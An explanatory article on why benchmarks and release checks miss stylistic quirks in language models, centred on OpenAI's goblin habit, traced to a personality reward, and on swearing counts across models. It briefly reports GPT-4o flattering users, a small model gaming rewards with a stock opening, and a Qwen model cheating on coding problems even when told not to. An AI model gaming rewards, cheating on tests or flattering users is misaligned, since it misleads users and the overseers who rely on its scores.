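# Why benchmarks miss stylistic quirks in deployed language models, and how the quirks are found

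## What a stylistic quirk is and how models are checked before release

A stylistic quirk in a language model is a habit of wording, tone or format that appears across many answers and that the developer did not intend. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They write by choosing one small piece of text after another, and training sometimes leaves them with odd preferences among the pieces. In 2025 and 2026, several of OpenAI's models used goblins in metaphors far more often than anyone had asked for. In April 2025, an update made GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. TechRound reported on a milder case from March 2026, when OpenAI set out to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ordinary answers, meaning cliffhangers like "You'll never believe…".

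The definition includes intent because style by itself is not a fault. A developer may want a cheerful model or a terse one, and a manner it asked for is a design decision even if readers dislike it. The habit must also recur across unrelated prompts, such as questions about tax, pasta and Python, because models pick their words partly at random and one strange comparison may be an accident. Finally, a single instance usually does no harm, so a reviewer who reads one answer finds nothing to object to, which makes quirks hard to catch. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's own history of the goblin habit, describes a lone "little goblin" as harmless and even charming. Flattery is a borderline case, because one flattering answer to a person about to do something rash can do damage on its own.

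A quirk can be as narrow as one word, stock phrase or mannerism and still reach a large audience, because so few models serve so many people. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a billion weekly users. If each received one answer a week, a quirk that appeared in one answer in a thousand would still reach a million of them. Narrow habits can also turn up outside the setting where they are strongest. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Northeastern Global News (2026) shows that goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4% under ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, but also by 737.3% under "Quirky" and 452.9% under "Cynical".

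### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages, and a quirk can enter at any of them. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety document published with a release), lists the data sources for the company's recent models: public internet text, material from partner organisations, and text that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent style of its own.

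A model learns its manner of answering through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the examples come from humans or from existing models. A newer model can therefore pick up an older model's verbal habits from the examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several signals at once, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developer also decides how much weight each signal carries. If two answers are equally correct, safe and helpful, but another signal slightly favors playful metaphors,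 training makes the answer with more of them more likely. Over many prompts, this slight preference can become a conspicuous habit.

The system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the conversation, comes last. It steers tone without retraining. For example, the system prompt for the Nerdy personality included instructions for "playful use of language". It is also the quickest thing to change. When OpenAI undid the flattering GPT‑4o update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the older model on Monday, and that took about 24 hours.

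### The checks before release

OpenAI's May 2025 account of the GPT‑4o episode lists the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time.

Offline evaluations score a model's responses to stored prompts, without live users. OpenAI ran them on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the results as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff also held long, open-ended conversations with the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". They judged whether the model felt helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog note on OpenAI's post, took the phrase as yet more evidence that the whole industry runs on "vibes".

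Safety evaluations test a model on prompts like those a malicious user might write and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model that doesn't meet a fixed bar is not released. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it also tested whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In red teaming, testers inside and outside the company deliberately attack such a model to see how well it withstands known harms, and they sometimes find new ones.

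After all this, a small share of real users received the new model in an A/B test, a live comparison between two versions. The test covered their ordinary conversations and produced aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

None of these checks would reliably catch a model's habit of mentioning goblins. The safety tests look for harm, and this habit causes none. The A/B test gives an overall result for the model but not the reasons for it. An offline evaluation would catch the habit only if somebody had thought to write a test for it, and in spring 2025 OpenAI had no such test even for flattery, a risk its staff had discussed for some time. A vibe check could catch it, because a person reads the output for how it is written, but only if that person sees the habit often enough to notice it.

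OpenAI has since changed the routine. In the same document, it committed to treating personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, adding flattery tests, and introducing an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) lists targeted evaluations, red teaming and "other checks" as parts of the safety review, and adds deployment simulation. In this method, OpenAI takes past conversations, replaces the old model's answer with one from the unreleased model, and counts how often undesired behaviour appears. By July, OpenAI was including forecasts from this method in the system card for GPT‑5.6. For GPT‑6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI also described automated red teaming and repeat tests against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its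 refusals) from earlier rounds. It also commissions independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and trials by subject experts from outside the company.

The June 2026 account is the current one for the safety review. The newest list of areas tested is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October. Its headings include jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, obedience to restrictions and deception of users, and a harmless tic of wording fits under none of these. The May 2025 list still describes the whole routine more fully, because vibe checks and A/B tests do not appear in the June account. At least the live testing has continued. In August 2026 OpenAI cited results from "online experimentation" on answers about self-harm and mental health. These sources all describe one company, and other developers may work differently.

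### Scores, prevalence and slices

In an invented example, a laboratory tests a new model on 1,000 stored prompts, half arithmetic problems and half history questions, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each set of prompts, together with its marking rule, is a benchmark. The model gets 90% of the arithmetic and 80% of the history right. The laboratory publishes the average, 85%, which is an aggregate score and is the same as the previous model's.

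Then somebody reads the answers and notices that the new model compares something to a lighthouse in 20 of its 1,000 answers, a prevalence of 2%. The old model did it twice. These comparisons don't affect the 85% score because they don't make a correct answer wrong.

Suppose further that 100 of the prompts ran with a "storyteller" setting switched on, and that 15 of the 20 lighthouses appeared in the answers to those prompts. Those 100 prompts are a slice, a part of the test set that shares some feature. Prevalence is 15% inside the slice and about 0.6% outside it (5 answers in 900). People who chose the storyteller would see a lighthouse in about one of every seven answers and might well complain, while most other users would find the complaints puzzling.

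Press reports on quirks tend to give a percentage rise, which is different from all of these. Going from 2 lighthouses in 1,000 answers to 20 is a rise of 900%, but 98% of the answers still have none. A benchmark's error rate also does not measure prevalence if its prompts were chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI built many of its August 2026 safety tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

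### Why quirks matter, and the case for leaving them alone

Users notice a model's style, and it affects whether they trust the product. Entrepreneur reported that ChatGPT users felt "infantilized" by a soothing tone that assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. In March 2026, OpenAI responded with a new model that it promised "reduces the cringe". Two months later it released another default model with fewer gratuitous emoji, and Axios observed in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that even subtle changes of tone can set off a backlash. This evidence is anecdotal, and we can't tell from complaints on Reddit how many users were unbothered.

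A more lasting concern is that new models can pick up quirks from old ones. Developers fine-tune new models partly on old models' answers, so a quirk that nobody removes can end up in the new training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5. Chatbot text that people post online could also pass on quirks through pretraining.

Quirks are also useful because they can reveal faults in training. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal that had been favouring creature metaphors without anyone's knowledge. A similar fault could just as easily favour something much harder to notice than goblins, such as a readiness to agree.

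Many people like the quirks, or at least do not mind them. OpenAI leaves open whether the goblins were delightful or annoying, and it published a command for programmers who wanted them back. Removing every mannerism would presumably make the model blander and take staff time away from worse problems. These seem to be good reasons to tolerate the mannerisms, but they are weaker reasons not to investigate them, because a quirk can be likeable even if the reward that produced it was flawed.

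### The swearing of August 2026

Under this definition, whether a behavior is a quirk depends on what the developer intended, and people outside the company often cannot find that out. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, published on 20 August 2026, Graham Barlow described a chat about a Netflix series in which ChatGPT used the f-word before he did, though he had said "God damn". His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes a recipe in which ChatGPT added an expletive to the phrase "thinly sliced green onions". The increase roughly coincided with a change of default model for free users, from GPT‑5.5 to GPT‑5.6 Luna. OpenAI declined to comment. One Australian user welcomed the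 change, saying that conversations now felt much more natural.

Punto Informatico's *Perché ChatGPT è più volgare?* called the swearing a choice, not a bug, citing the Model Spec that OpenAI had updated on 18 August. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT avoids profanity by default, but context can override this guideline even when the user doesn't explicitly ask for profanity, as when they ask the model to talk like a real pirate. On this reading, ChatGPT swore with people who swear. Some users had reached the same conclusion, including Alexis Boger, who joked to a friend about having broken ChatGPT because it had started to mirror Boger's profanity-laced style. In a loosely similar case, GPT‑4o produced insults and threats after sustained hostility in a study by Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University, covered by Euronews (2026). OpenAI pointed out that this older model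 is no longer available.

Mirroring would explain why some people saw more swearing than others, but it explains the timing less well. ChatGPT's users did not all become coarser in August, so if its answers did, the more likely cause is a change OpenAI made to the model or its instructions. A guideline that tolerates swearing in some contexts is also weak evidence that OpenAI wanted more of it, and the date of an update does not show that the passage on profanity was new. When OpenAI announced the August models, it listed changes of style, including more direct answers, tighter formatting and a more consistent tone, but did not mention swearing. That omission proves little, because OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not announce the GPT‑4o update in advance either, as it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

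These reports also didn't give a rate. Some of the apparent surge may have come from increased attention, since a few striking screenshots can set thousands of people looking for more. An outsider could test that by giving the old and new models the same prompts without profanity, as long as both remained available, and counting how often the quirk appeared in each. The count still wouldn't show what OpenAI had meant to train. Only OpenAI can report that, and in the case of the goblins, it did not know it was rewarding them.

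## How the goblin habit passed through several OpenAI releases

OpenAI's models used the word "goblin" more and more over about six months before the company explained why. OpenAI noticed a rise after the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, a larger one with GPT‑5.4 in March 2026, and another with GPT‑5.5 in April. Almost all the evidence about the cause comes from the history OpenAI published on 29 April 2026, in which the company investigates itself using data that outsiders cannot inspect. But the account is unusually detailed, so readers can follow the diagnosis and judge how much each step proves.

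### Three rises in six months

Users first complained that GPT‑5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, without mentioning goblins. OpenAI responded by checking the model's answers for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Without that request, OpenAI would probably have had no figure for either word. The company acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT‑5.1.

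OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. That was defensible, since a rare word can almost triple in frequency and remain rare, and nobody had yet linked the mentions of creatures to a fault in training. But repeating the count for each new model would have taken little work, and OpenAI does not mention doing so before GPT‑5.4.

By then users were counting goblins themselves. In March the Hacker News user pants2, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, reported three goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast", and estimated that the word appeared in more than half of all conversations. Another user reported a goblin or gremlin every hour. One reply pointed out that engineers already talk of "gremlins in the machine", so the model might have learned to use such words as shorthand for hidden trouble. Another suspected that the words were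 a watermark. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gave more examples, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". People who start such threads have usually seen more goblins than most users, so their estimates are a poor guide to what a typical user saw.

In its second investigation, OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy personality, which it retired in mid‑March. Goblin mentions in GPT‑5.4 Thinking then dropped. But they rose above GPT‑5.4's level in GPT‑5.5, which never offered Nerdy, so the habit did not depend on that setting alone. GPT‑5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tried the new model in Codex, the company's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces one exchange, in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked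 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

### The split by personality

The diagnosis began with a division of ChatGPT's traffic according to the personality that each user had selected. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions. To compare it with the rest of the traffic, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

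(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Retiring the personality would still have left the third of goblin mentions that came from other settings.

OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but there are other possible explanations. People who choose the Nerdy personality may ask more questions about games and fantasy. The Nerdy system prompt also included instructions to use language playfully and acknowledge the strangeness of the world, and OpenAI concedes that this explains part of the pattern.

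Changes over time are harder to explain this way. The table compares GPT‑5.2 with GPT‑5.4, using values from an OpenAI chart. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* gives the figures for Nerdy, Quirky and Cynical and describes the bottom row. The figures for Friendly and Default come from the newsletter Learn AI Repeat, a weaker source.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the earlier level |
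|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Professional, Efficient | little change or a slight fall | about 1 |

Users' interests are unlikely to have changed enough between December and March to produce forty times as many goblins. Unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt in those months, which it does not mention, the model itself must have changed. If the 78‑fold gap belongs to GPT‑5.4 and default answers are typical of the remaining traffic, the gap under GPT‑5.2 was only about threefold (78 × 1.64 / 39.8), so the same comparison in December would have given much weaker evidence.

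### The reward comparison

OpenAI now suspected that the habit came from the part of training that teaches a model to follow a personality setting. During reinforcement learning, a model answers the same task many times. With help from Codex, the researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, and looked at how the reward signals had scored each group. They needed to compare answers to the same task because answers about folklore mention goblins more often than answers about tax, and may score higher or lower for unrelated reasons.

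In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. This is the most direct evidence in the account because it connects mentions of creatures to a score used in training.

OpenAI does not say how many datasets it examined, so the 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210, which would be much stronger evidence. It also does not give the size of the scoring advantage or name the model whose training it audited, so it is unclear whether the same reward accounts for the first rise, in November. The comparison also cannot show whether the reward favored the goblins themselves, because an answer that mentions one is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have responded to the playfulness. This distinction hardly matters for the model's habits, since training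 reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including the incidental parts.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut of this kind in a much smaller model. The researchers trained several models on preferences between answers and asked GPT‑4o to look for stylistic oddities in their responses. The smallest model, Qwen3‑0.6B, opened nearly every response with "Unfortunately". Many of these responses were truthful, and the researchers concluded that the model had probably learned an opening that earned high rewards whatever came after it.

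### Tracking the habit outside its setting

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it alone did not explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, both with the prompt and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both sets of samples. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

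Similar relative growth does not mean similar rates, so goblins may still have been very rare in the samples without the prompt. But the claim of similar growth does not fit well with the figures from deployed models, where goblin mentions grew about fortyfold with the Nerdy personality and by 64% with the default. The first comparison follows samples within training, while the second compares two released models' answers to real users, who bring their own questions and settings. Later stages of training may also have suppressed goblins in default answers. OpenAI does not address the discrepancy.

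Two rates that rise together could also have a common cause, such as a second reward signal that favors mentions of creatures less strongly. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI does not report such a run, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

### From rewarded answers to training data

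OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have carried the habit further. The Nerdy reward gives high scores to playful answers, some of which mention goblins. Training makes similar answers more likely, so goblins appear more often in the model's rollouts, the answers it writes during reinforcement learning. Developers then reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model trained on those examples uses the word more often, and if developers also reuse its answers as examples, the next round starts from a higher rate.

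When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT‑5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data therefore contained examples that the loop could have reinforced, but the search does not show how many of them began as Nerdy answers or how much they added to the habit.

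Outside researchers have since tested part of this story. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary user questions and always include the word "Goblin". They then fine‑tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3‑4B and Llama‑3.1‑8B, on those answers. They trained each copy with a single system prompt, then counted its mentions of goblins under that prompt and others.

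The habit spread widely to other prompts when the models were trained with the bland prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3‑4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and in 39.4% on average with other prompts. Llama's rates were 60.1% and 50.5%.

The researchers also trained the goblin habit using the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which describes an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others, so the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, contrary to what OpenAI's account would suggest.

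One proposed explanation for why some habits spread is that a model has a default manner which influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared manner, so the new habit appears everywhere, while training under a more unusual persona has a more local effect. Across four trained behaviours, habits stayed narrower when the model's internal response to the training prompt was further from its response to no system prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

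When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins only under particular system prompts, the word appeared in 63.8% of answers under those prompts and 0.4% under others. Their two-stage experiment comes closer to OpenAI's situation. They first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, which produced a rate of 46.4% under the other prompts. Further goblin training under the particular prompts raised that rate to 68.0%, although none of this training used the other prompts. Rewarding a habit under some prompts can therefore strengthen it under others once it is part of the model's default style.

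This makes the reuse of old answers look like the more important route. Goblins in GPT‑5.5's general fine‑tuning data would have affected the model's default style directly, whereas the effects of Nerdy training alone might have stayed fairly contained. But the evidence is indirect, because the goblin experiments used supervised fine‑tuning on models far smaller than OpenAI's, with a goblin in every example. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more widely. In a separate experiment by the same group, Qwen3‑4B learned to cheat on coding problems under an ordinary programmer's prompt, and then cheated in 53.6% of answers under a prompt that forbade it.

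### The fixes and the Codex instruction

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Together with the retirement of Nerdy, these changes address the cause, but they came too late for GPT‑5.5. For that model, OpenAI instead added a line to the instructions Codex gives it, forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals and creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

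The public saw the patch before OpenAI explained it, because OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command‑line tool. The line appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes an Ars Technica report that the full instructions ran to more than 3,500 words. A Reddit thread drew attention to the line, according to Kerns (2026) in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*. On 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted the line on his blog, Wired reported on it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT‑6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI published its history of the habit the next day. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, reasoned that the model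 would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line, because developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible.

An instruction of this kind hides a habit without removing it. The command that OpenAI published for fans of the goblins deletes every line containing "goblins" from the stored instructions and starts Codex with the rest. The instruction also applied only to Codex. One ChatGPT user who had asked for a wry sense of humour reported goblins and tiny hats in every other turn of a conversation with GPT‑5.5.

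To contain the habit during training, Zhao and colleagues gave the model some of its own earlier answers, written without a system prompt, to imitate alongside the goblin examples. In Qwen3‑4B this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 62.7%. A developer could use a similar method to confine a playful style to one personality, though nobody has reported trying it on a commercial chatbot.

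### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI never states how many answers in a thousand contained a goblin. It gives only rises, shares and comparisons, which don't show how often users saw the word. A 175% rise could take it from one answer in 100,000 to about three, or from one in a hundred to about three. Most users would never notice the first rise, but the second would be a nuisance. Without a rate, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI was right not to worry in November.

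OpenAI does not name the evaluations that its models passed while the habit grew. It says only that the habit did not show up as "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric". The system card for GPT‑5.5 gives some of this detail, reporting scores on difficult prompts about harassment, violence, self‑harm and similar subjects. GPT‑5.5 performed about as well overall as GPT‑5.4 Thinking. It scored 0.822 on harassment, against 0.706 for GPT‑5.1 Thinking, so this measure improved over the same releases in which mentions of goblins increased.

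The history includes no independent check, but some outside evidence supports the basic observation. LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic. It said the plot confirmed the phenomenon, and that it had not instructed the models to avoid mentioning the creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays this statement and also reports an hour of small tests that found very little. GPT‑5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

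GPT‑5.2 produced far more goblins in the one‑word tests, including eight out of ten when the prompt asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". OpenAI saw the reverse in real use, where GPT‑5.4 was much worse. The habit showed up in metaphors, which a one‑word answer has no room for. The author took the results as evidence that the habit was not a side effect of training on human feedback, and leaned towards a quirk of coding personas. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published its own explanation, attributing the habit to a reward signal.

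### How outsiders read the case

One of the better early guesses came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. A commenter on the LessWrong post later declared him right. He was right about the exaggeration, but his claim about the raters is unconfirmed because OpenAI does not say whether people or another model produced the Nerdy scores. Mother Jones nevertheless says human evaluators preferred the playful answers, and Christoph Riedl, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, also attributed the habit to human feedback.

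Riedl's main argument in his interview with Northeastern Global News is that companies are under pressure to release models, have limited capacity to test them, and may not discover an unwanted behaviour for months once a long training run has begun. This fits GPT‑5.5 well, since OpenAI began training it before understanding the fault in its predecessor. It is a weaker explanation for GPT‑5.1, because OpenAI had tested for the word and decided that the result did not matter much. More testing capacity would not obviously have changed that decision.

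Riedl also thinks people were lucky to get goblins and not something like white supremacy. Northeastern Global News and Mother Jones both mention Grok, xAI's chatbot, which repeatedly raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The comparison is weak on causes, because xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised modification, while the goblins came from a reward that OpenAI deliberately set up but misunderstood. Riedl's worry does not depend on the comparison, since the feedback loop that spread the goblins could also spread a harmful habit.

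### After GPT‑5.5

The best test of the repair is how often creatures appear in models that OpenAI trained entirely after it removed the reward and filtered the data. OpenAI's history stops at GPT‑5.5 and doesn't include that figure. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence available up to 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements of verbal tics for any company's newest releases. The closest OpenAI source it cites is a September note on the style of GPT‑6 Sol and Luna, which covers stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low‑value detail. Its evidence is selected pairs of answers, with no overall rate for any tic. The goblins may well be gone, but OpenAI has not published a count that would let outsiders confirm it.

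## What benchmark scoring and averaging throw away

The goblin habit never showed up as a drop in test scores, and following one answer through a benchmark shows why. Suppose a prompt asks how many boxes a baker needs for 84 rolls if each box holds 12. The model calls each box a greedy little goblin that swallows a dozen rolls. It then divides 84 by 12 and ends its reply with "7". A short program takes the last number in the reply, compares it with the stored answer and records a 1. It would have recorded the same 1 for "84 ÷ 12 = 7". The laboratory then averages the marks for all 1,000 prompts and publishes a score of 80%.

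*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of reference answers and a scoring function. A model's wording can affect its score only through that function, and in the bakery example the function uses a single number. The coding benchmark SWE-Bench uses unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of software works. Comments in the code don't affect the results of these tests, so a repair that passes would still pass if its comments were full of references to goblins.

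Test designers have good reason not to score wording. If a mathematics test deducted marks for odd metaphors, nobody could tell whether a lower score reflected worse mathematics or worse writing.

Tests of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, often discard even more. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual measure as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts. The Institute gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 computer-security puzzles, and one success earned full credit for a puzzle. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, but the score recorded only one yes or no for every ten transcripts.

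The newest models from the study's two anonymous developers both solved 55% of the puzzles, but their scores don't show how differently they behaved. One of them, which the Institute calls A4, wavered between approaches and wrote its reasoning as comments inside Python scripts. The other, B5, left more than three-quarters of its commentary messages blank, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about usage policy.

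### Grading one answer at a time

Even a scoring rule that covered style could miss a quirk, because a benchmark normally marks each answer separately. An editor who read forty answers with a goblin in each would probably complain by the fifth, but a grader who sees only one answer at a time can't notice the repetition.

A grader can tell from a single answer whether it is correct, but needs many answers to tell whether a model overuses a word. The arithmetic is no harder than for correctness. Someone marks each answer 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is the prevalence. But someone must first decide to look for goblins, and must also have a baseline, such as the previous model's rate, to judge whether the prevalence is high.

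A fixed penalty for every mention of a goblin would not solve this, because it would also lower the score of a good answer about folklore. A penalty small enough to have little effect on that answer might also be too small to reveal the habit.

Counting every occurrence of a word can also make repetition within one answer look like a habit across many. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), by the model-testing firm Vals AI, examines 2,655 runs by a model of that name from the company Thinking Machines. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The f-word appeared 316 times, but 241 of those uses came from two runs in which the model had fallen into a loop, including one reply of more than 500,000 characters. Only 50 runs, or 1.9%, contained the word at all.

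The total also depends on spelling. In one run, the model wrote a censored form of the word 787 times and the full form five times, but the counting rules excluded the censored form. The share of runs that contain the word is less sensitive to spelling, because that run counts once either way.

### How averaging dilutes a change

Suppose that a quirk does affect correctness in one slice of a test. The aggregate score is the sum of each slice's score multiplied by its weight, which is usually its share of the prompts. If the weights stay the same, the change in the total is:

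change in total = (weight of slice 1 × change in slice 1) + (weight of slice 2 × change in slice 2) + …

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If a slice with the same share of a benchmark's prompts drops by 10 points and nothing else changes, the overall score falls by 0.025 × 10 = 0.25 points.

A change this small disappears in the ordinary noise of the test. The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically move if the laboratory drew a new set of similar prompts. For a score of 80% on 1,000 prompts it is:

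√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

The drop is therefore about a fifth of one standard error. The slice contains 25 of the test's prompts, of which the old model got about 20 right and the new one got 17 or 18. Using the same prompts for both models removes some of the noise, but two or three extra mistakes would still be poor evidence of a real change.

A longer test helps little. The laboratory would need about 100,000 prompts for a 0.25-point drop to equal two standard errors, even if it knew the earlier score exactly. If it tested only prompts from the affected slice, 64 would be enough for the 10-point drop to meet the same threshold, but it would have to know which slice to test. Dilution shrinks the drop by a factor of 40, so the number of prompts needed grows by the square of that factor, 1,600.

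Changes in different slices can also cancel out. A gain of about 0.26 points on 97.5% of the prompts would offset the 10-point drop on the other 2.5%. Many published indexes also average several benchmarks, which dilutes the change further. If the test is one of ten with equal weight, a 0.25-point drop in its score lowers the index by 0.025 points.

Average scores often hide large differences. Bohacek and colleagues cite earlier work on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, in which one model scored 54% overall but from 27% to 74% on individual topics.

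For most stylistic quirks, though, dilution is a secondary problem. The goblin in the bakery answer doesn't affect the score, so the score change in every slice is zero, and reweighting the slices can't reveal it. Dilution matters more once somebody counts the quirk itself, because prevalence is also an average.

### Swearing that the scores did not show

Vals AI extended its search to other companies' models in *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (11 November 2026). It looked for swear words, including "wtf", in the models' reasoning and messages across 200,353 runs by 102 models on 21 benchmarks. Eighty-eight of the models used none. At the other extreme, MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, used them in 267 of its 3,247 runs.

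Half of those runs came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a finished program and a description of its behaviour, and must rebuild it from scratch. The language the agent uses while working doesn't affect whether the rebuilt program works. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in about two-thirds of its ProgramBench runs, usually with "wtf", but in only 4.4% of its other runs.

24.kg's *Искусственный интеллект начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач*, a Russian-language news report on the findings, puts the total for all models at 635 runs with swearing. A reader could therefore meet three very different figures for the same behaviour:

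| Runs included | Number of runs | Runs with swearing | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro on ProgramBench | 198 | 133 | 67% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro on all benchmarks | 3,247 | 267 | 8.2% |
| All 102 models | 200,353 | 635 | 0.3% |

All three are correct. Someone who had only the last would reasonably conclude that language models rarely swear, and would miss a model that swears in most attempts at one kind of work.

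The swearing seems to have started with a new version of the model. MiMo V2.5 Pro, which Xiaomi released in April, swore in none of its 198 runs on Terminal-Bench 4, while V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198. On the Code Migration benchmark, V2.5 Pro swore in none of 140 runs and V2.6 Pro in 42 of 260. Both versions worked on the same benchmarks, so a difference in the kind of task probably doesn't explain the change.

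Every model that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models produced no swear words in 60,949 runs. Newer models also wrote far more text, which gave them more chances to swear, and 23 of the older models wrote too little for the absence of swearing to mean much. But the other 21 didn't swear in 38,080 runs.

The cause is unknown. According to an article from The Economist carried by the Hindustan Times, Connor Frank, who wrote the report, guesses that laboratories now train models on harder tasks. That could explain a general rise, but not why most of the newer models still don't swear.

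Later training may make a model swear more often. The company Fireworks trained Ember‑1 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to match its results with about 40% less reasoning text. In one comparison, Ember‑1 swore in 1.8% of its runs and Kimi K3 in 0.5%, an increase Fireworks presumably didn't intend. However, Ember‑1 had fewer than half as many runs, and a different mix of tasks could account for some of the gap.

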